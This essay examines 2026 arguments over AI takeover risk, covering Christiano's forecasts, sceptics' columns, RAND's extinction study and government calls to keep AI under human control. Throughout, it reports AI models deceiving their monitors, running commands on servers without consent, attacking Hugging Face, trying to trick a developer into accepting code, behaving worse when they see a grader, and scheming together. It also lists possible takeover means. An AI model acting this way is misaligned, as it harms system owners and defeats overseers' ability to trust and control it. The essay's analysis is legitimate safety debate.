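Christiano expected the real figure to be much lower than 50 per cent because companies would not go as fast as they could, though he still called the risk exceptionally high. His September figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. A steady risk of 4 per cent a year would add up over three years to

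1 − 0.96³ ≈ 0.115

or 11.5 per cent. To reach 15 per cent, the risk in the second and third years must average about 6 per cent.

He based his concern partly on the pace of progress. A year earlier, AI systems had acceptably completed less than 2 per cent of the jobs in a test where each job takes a freelance worker about ten hours. They now completed about 40 per cent. He argued that October's advances in mathematics had exceeded those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if research on AI itself sped up in the same way. He put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier, but had little confidence in the data.

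Christiano's argument about aims was simpler. "We are not very good at directing the AI systems we create", he told journalists before the lectures, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He described the harm from the summer's incidents as very small, but thought that similar behaviour by much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm. Like Amodei, he assumed that people's control over AI would not improve as fast as its abilities.

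Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who introduced Christiano to the audience, had also shortened his forecast. According to Myle, Hinton no longer thinks that systems more intelligent than people are at least a decade away. Hinton argues that a system can be intelligent without having goals compatible with ours, so a very capable system might not care what people want.

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether anyone could safely release the companies' strongest unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* quotes a researcher who expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the most advanced internal systems reportedly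 gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, they had gone further than the agents of July, since OpenAI had found little sign that those agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

These employees have seen models that outsiders have not, so they are worth listening to, but nobody else can check what they say. Both companies replied that they might slow their releases. Anthropic added that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. This is consistent with the events of July, when an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage.

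### Who still says that a machine cannot

Most of the sceptics who answered these warnings in the press no longer argued that a machine is limited to what its programmers put into it. Nolan Higdon, a media scholar, came closest to that argument in Random Lengths News on 1 October, where he called AI "not intelligent at all" and a glorified autocomplete that cannot create knowledge. He pointed to invented legal cases, wrong summaries and failed business projects, and repeated the suspicion that OpenAI's result on fluids came from other people's unpublished work.

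Seven weeks later Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Higdon's examples show that AI systems are unreliable, but a system can make many mistakes and still solve a problem its makers could not, if something catches the mistakes. In mathematics Lean catches them, but a lawyer who files a brief without checking the cases has no comparable safeguard.

Higdon had a low opinion of the machines' abilities but rejected the usual conclusion that they were therefore safe. He feared that people would let them make important decisions anyway, "handing the steering wheel of civilization to a runaway algorithm". This could happen even without a clever machine, if people trusted a bad one and later found that they could not do without it. Those who warn of superintelligence do not dispute this, though their proposals to slow the development of stronger models would do little about careless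 use of the existing ones.

Franzen, a journalist at VentureBeat, was reassured by the opposite assumption. He argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This contradicts the aims claim, because the machine would acquire a purpose that nobody had given it. Eliezer Yudkowsky believed something similar in 1998. The usual answer is Hinton's distinction between intelligence and goals, which shows that a capable machine need not value people, though one trained on human writing and human approval might still do so.

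### "Still under their handlers' control"

*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a column in the Los Angeles Times on 30 September, blamed people for the summer's incidents. It argued that the systems were still under their handlers' control, but that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and "taken their eyes off the ball". OpenAI had switched off safeguards to see what its models could do, and other companies had left systems running unattended.

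The column was right about the encouragement and the neglect, but neither amounts to control. OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. A company can be responsible for an attack it did not control, just as an owner is responsible when a dog slips its lead and bites someone.

The column also argued that people can control these systems if they make the effort. Much of the industry would agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He wanted laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

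Amodei has more trouble explaining why people would make those choices. He wrote in September that commercial competition can make the risks worse, and his own company, Anthropic, is one of the leaders. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has let outside evaluators in without waiting for its rivals, which shows that a company can take some precautions alone, but giving up a lead would be a much greater sacrifice.

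The column quoted Melanie Mitchell, one of the two sceptics in the Munk Debate of 2023. She complained that words such as "thinking", "learning" and "understanding" had misled people about computers since the field began. She saw reports of rogue agents escaping their cages and scheming together as the latest example, and blamed the people who had failed to set up a safe test.

Amodei's September essay illustrates Mitchell's complaint when it describes OpenAI's agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificing themselves for the group. A reader who takes this literally will expect the same devotion everywhere, but the worst conduct of Anthropic's Hacker Opus, for example, depended on its seeing a grader. Mitchell's advice about words therefore helps predict what a system will do next. It does not change the fact, which needs no metaphor to describe, that programs ran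 commands on servers without the owner's consent.

As its last example, the column reported that the American military had relied on AI to identify a target in Iran that was in fact a primary school, and that the bombing killed as many as 180 people. The admiral in charge, Brad Cooper, said that humans would always make the final decision, but that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The column concluded that people need watching more than machines do. Norbert Wiener would have noticed this speed, because a person who has the final decision but little time to examine it can lose much of his ability to use his authority.

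### What takeover needs besides ability

The column in the Los Angeles Times quotes Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at RAND, as saying that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts, because each depends on untestable assumptions about later events. His argument did not rely on the limits of machines. In 2025 he and his colleagues had examined three ways in which AI might cause human extinction.

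- **Nuclear weapons.** They concluded that AI could not "at present" cause their use, because of strict safeguards in the systems of command. That could change if governments made AI models part of the decision to launch, or if a model gained unauthorised access.
- **Pathogens.** They found that progress in AI might transform the design of synthetic pathogens. In their scenario people still directed and carried out the attack.
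- **Geoengineering.** They considered deliberate manipulation of the climate and judged that this too would require human action.

They did not rule out extinction, but thought that anyone attempting it would have to overcome major constraints.

The report is good evidence that intelligence alone is not enough to kill everyone. The summer's incidents weaken that evidence only a little. They showed that models can enter ordinary company servers without permission, and RAND had named unauthorised access as something that could change its conclusion about nuclear weapons. But launch systems are much more strictly protected than the servers of a company that hosts AI models. The other two scenarios require people to act, and a machine might deceive them into it, as Mythos 5 tried to do with a software developer. That attempt failed, and persuading someone to accept code is far easier than persuading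 a laboratory to make a plague.

RAND's study was also about extinction rather than takeover. In a takeover, people lose control permanently, but they may all survive. A system that ran the banks, the power grid and the government's communications could be impossible to remove even if it killed no one, so showing that extinction is difficult does not show that takeover is difficult.

Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions is harder for people who warn of AI takeover to answer. Coxon admitted on X that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", and said he needed to work on it. One defence is that a prediction can be sound without the details. A beginner who plays Stockfish can be sure of losing even though he can't say which moves will beat him. But that confidence comes from the thousands of games Stockfish has played under fixed rules, and there is no such record for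 a contest between AI and governments. Parts of the case can be tested, such as whether models break out of confinement or whether monitors notice, but whether this would lead to a permanent loss of control remains a matter of judgement.

*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a physicist's essay in Live Science, pointed to a more practical obstacle, AI's dependence on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, technicians and long supply chains. In most scenarios, it argued, cutting off one of these would stop the AI. It added that a truly intelligent system would see that destroying its own industrial support was self-defeating. The physicist thought AI was more likely to prove too expensive for what it did and end in "the great disappointment".

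Dependence on people is a good reason for a machine not to exterminate them, at least until robots can do their work. It is a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge, since kings depended on farmers and still ruled them. Cutting off the power works only if the software runs nowhere else and people can manage without it. People who warn of a takeover still have to explain how a system would keep millions of engineers and technicians working once they wanted it gone. Christiano listed manipulation, new weapons and the seizure of robots as possible means, but listing them does not show that they would succeed.

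The essay accepted much of the access reply. It argued that the worst harm would probably come from limited, narrow-objective systems that people had connected to critical infrastructure, and that advanced AI was more likely to gain control by influencing people than by fighting them.

Franzen also argued that people could fight a hostile AI with other AIs of similar power. This works only if those other systems reliably do what people want. Amodei, too, expects AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. But Christiano pointed out that people will soon need AI to check other AI, which is risky if the checkers share the faults they are meant to find.

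Franzen was most afraid of people who use AI to oppress or kill other people. Amodei's essay also lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers of AI, so he and Franzen disagree mainly about whether human misuse or AI takeover deserves more attention. Some precautions help against both, since a model that cannot break into a power station is safer whether it is following a terrorist's orders or acting on its own.

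### Who gains from the warnings

Several critics asked why companies would advertise their own product as deadly. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who also sits on a risk council at OpenAI, told Gulf News that the stories were science fiction, and that they tempted the leading laboratories because those laboratories "recruit certain types of folks". The Los Angeles Times column called warnings that make a product sound spectacularly powerful "doom-bragging". A leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives to investors before it sells shares, had mentioned "existential risks to humanity".

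The charge about recruitment is partly true, by Amodei's own account. He wrote in November that many of the thousands of people Anthropic had recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. The prospectus is weaker evidence, because a company has legal reasons to tell investors about anything that might go badly wrong, and the column suggested prudence as one explanation. Alarm also does not reliably help the share price. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* mentions that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the morning of the Axios report, although one morning's trading does not show why they fell.

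Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. This makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't show that he was right, and it doesn't apply to executives who kept their shares.

Financial interests can favor reassurances as well as warnings. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, called the fears a distraction, though he also said that the labs would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe. Anyone who dismisses warnings because of the speaker's financial interest would have to dismiss reassurances like his too.

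Karpf (2026) made better use of the point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He granted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he objected to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. His argument is about who should decide, and it holds whether or not the warnings are true.

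Amodei's answer was to give independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops inside the companies. Such evaluators can help only if they can tell outsiders what they find. Christiano complained in Toronto that companies still held the crucial information. He said three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had spent weeks examining Anthropic's private data and reached conclusions like his about the pace of progress, but could not publish the results.

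### Control as something to secure

Governments were initially suspicious of Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected it on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Neither objection relied on the idea that machines cannot escape control. The Korea Times reported that Xi Jinping had already warned in July that people needed to keep AI from evading human control.

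By the end of November, governments were saying that they had to act to keep AI under human control. The White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

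These leaders have at least stopped treating the programming objection as settled, since nobody would negotiate to keep control of a machine that could not escape it. But they are saying what they think is prudent, and politicians have been wrong about technology before. "Human control" is vague enough to suit governments that want different things. One may mean that people can always switch a system off, and another that the state decides who may use it. An agreement would need a way for each country to check what the other's companies were training, and Amodei, who wants such an agreement, acknowledges that this would be hard.
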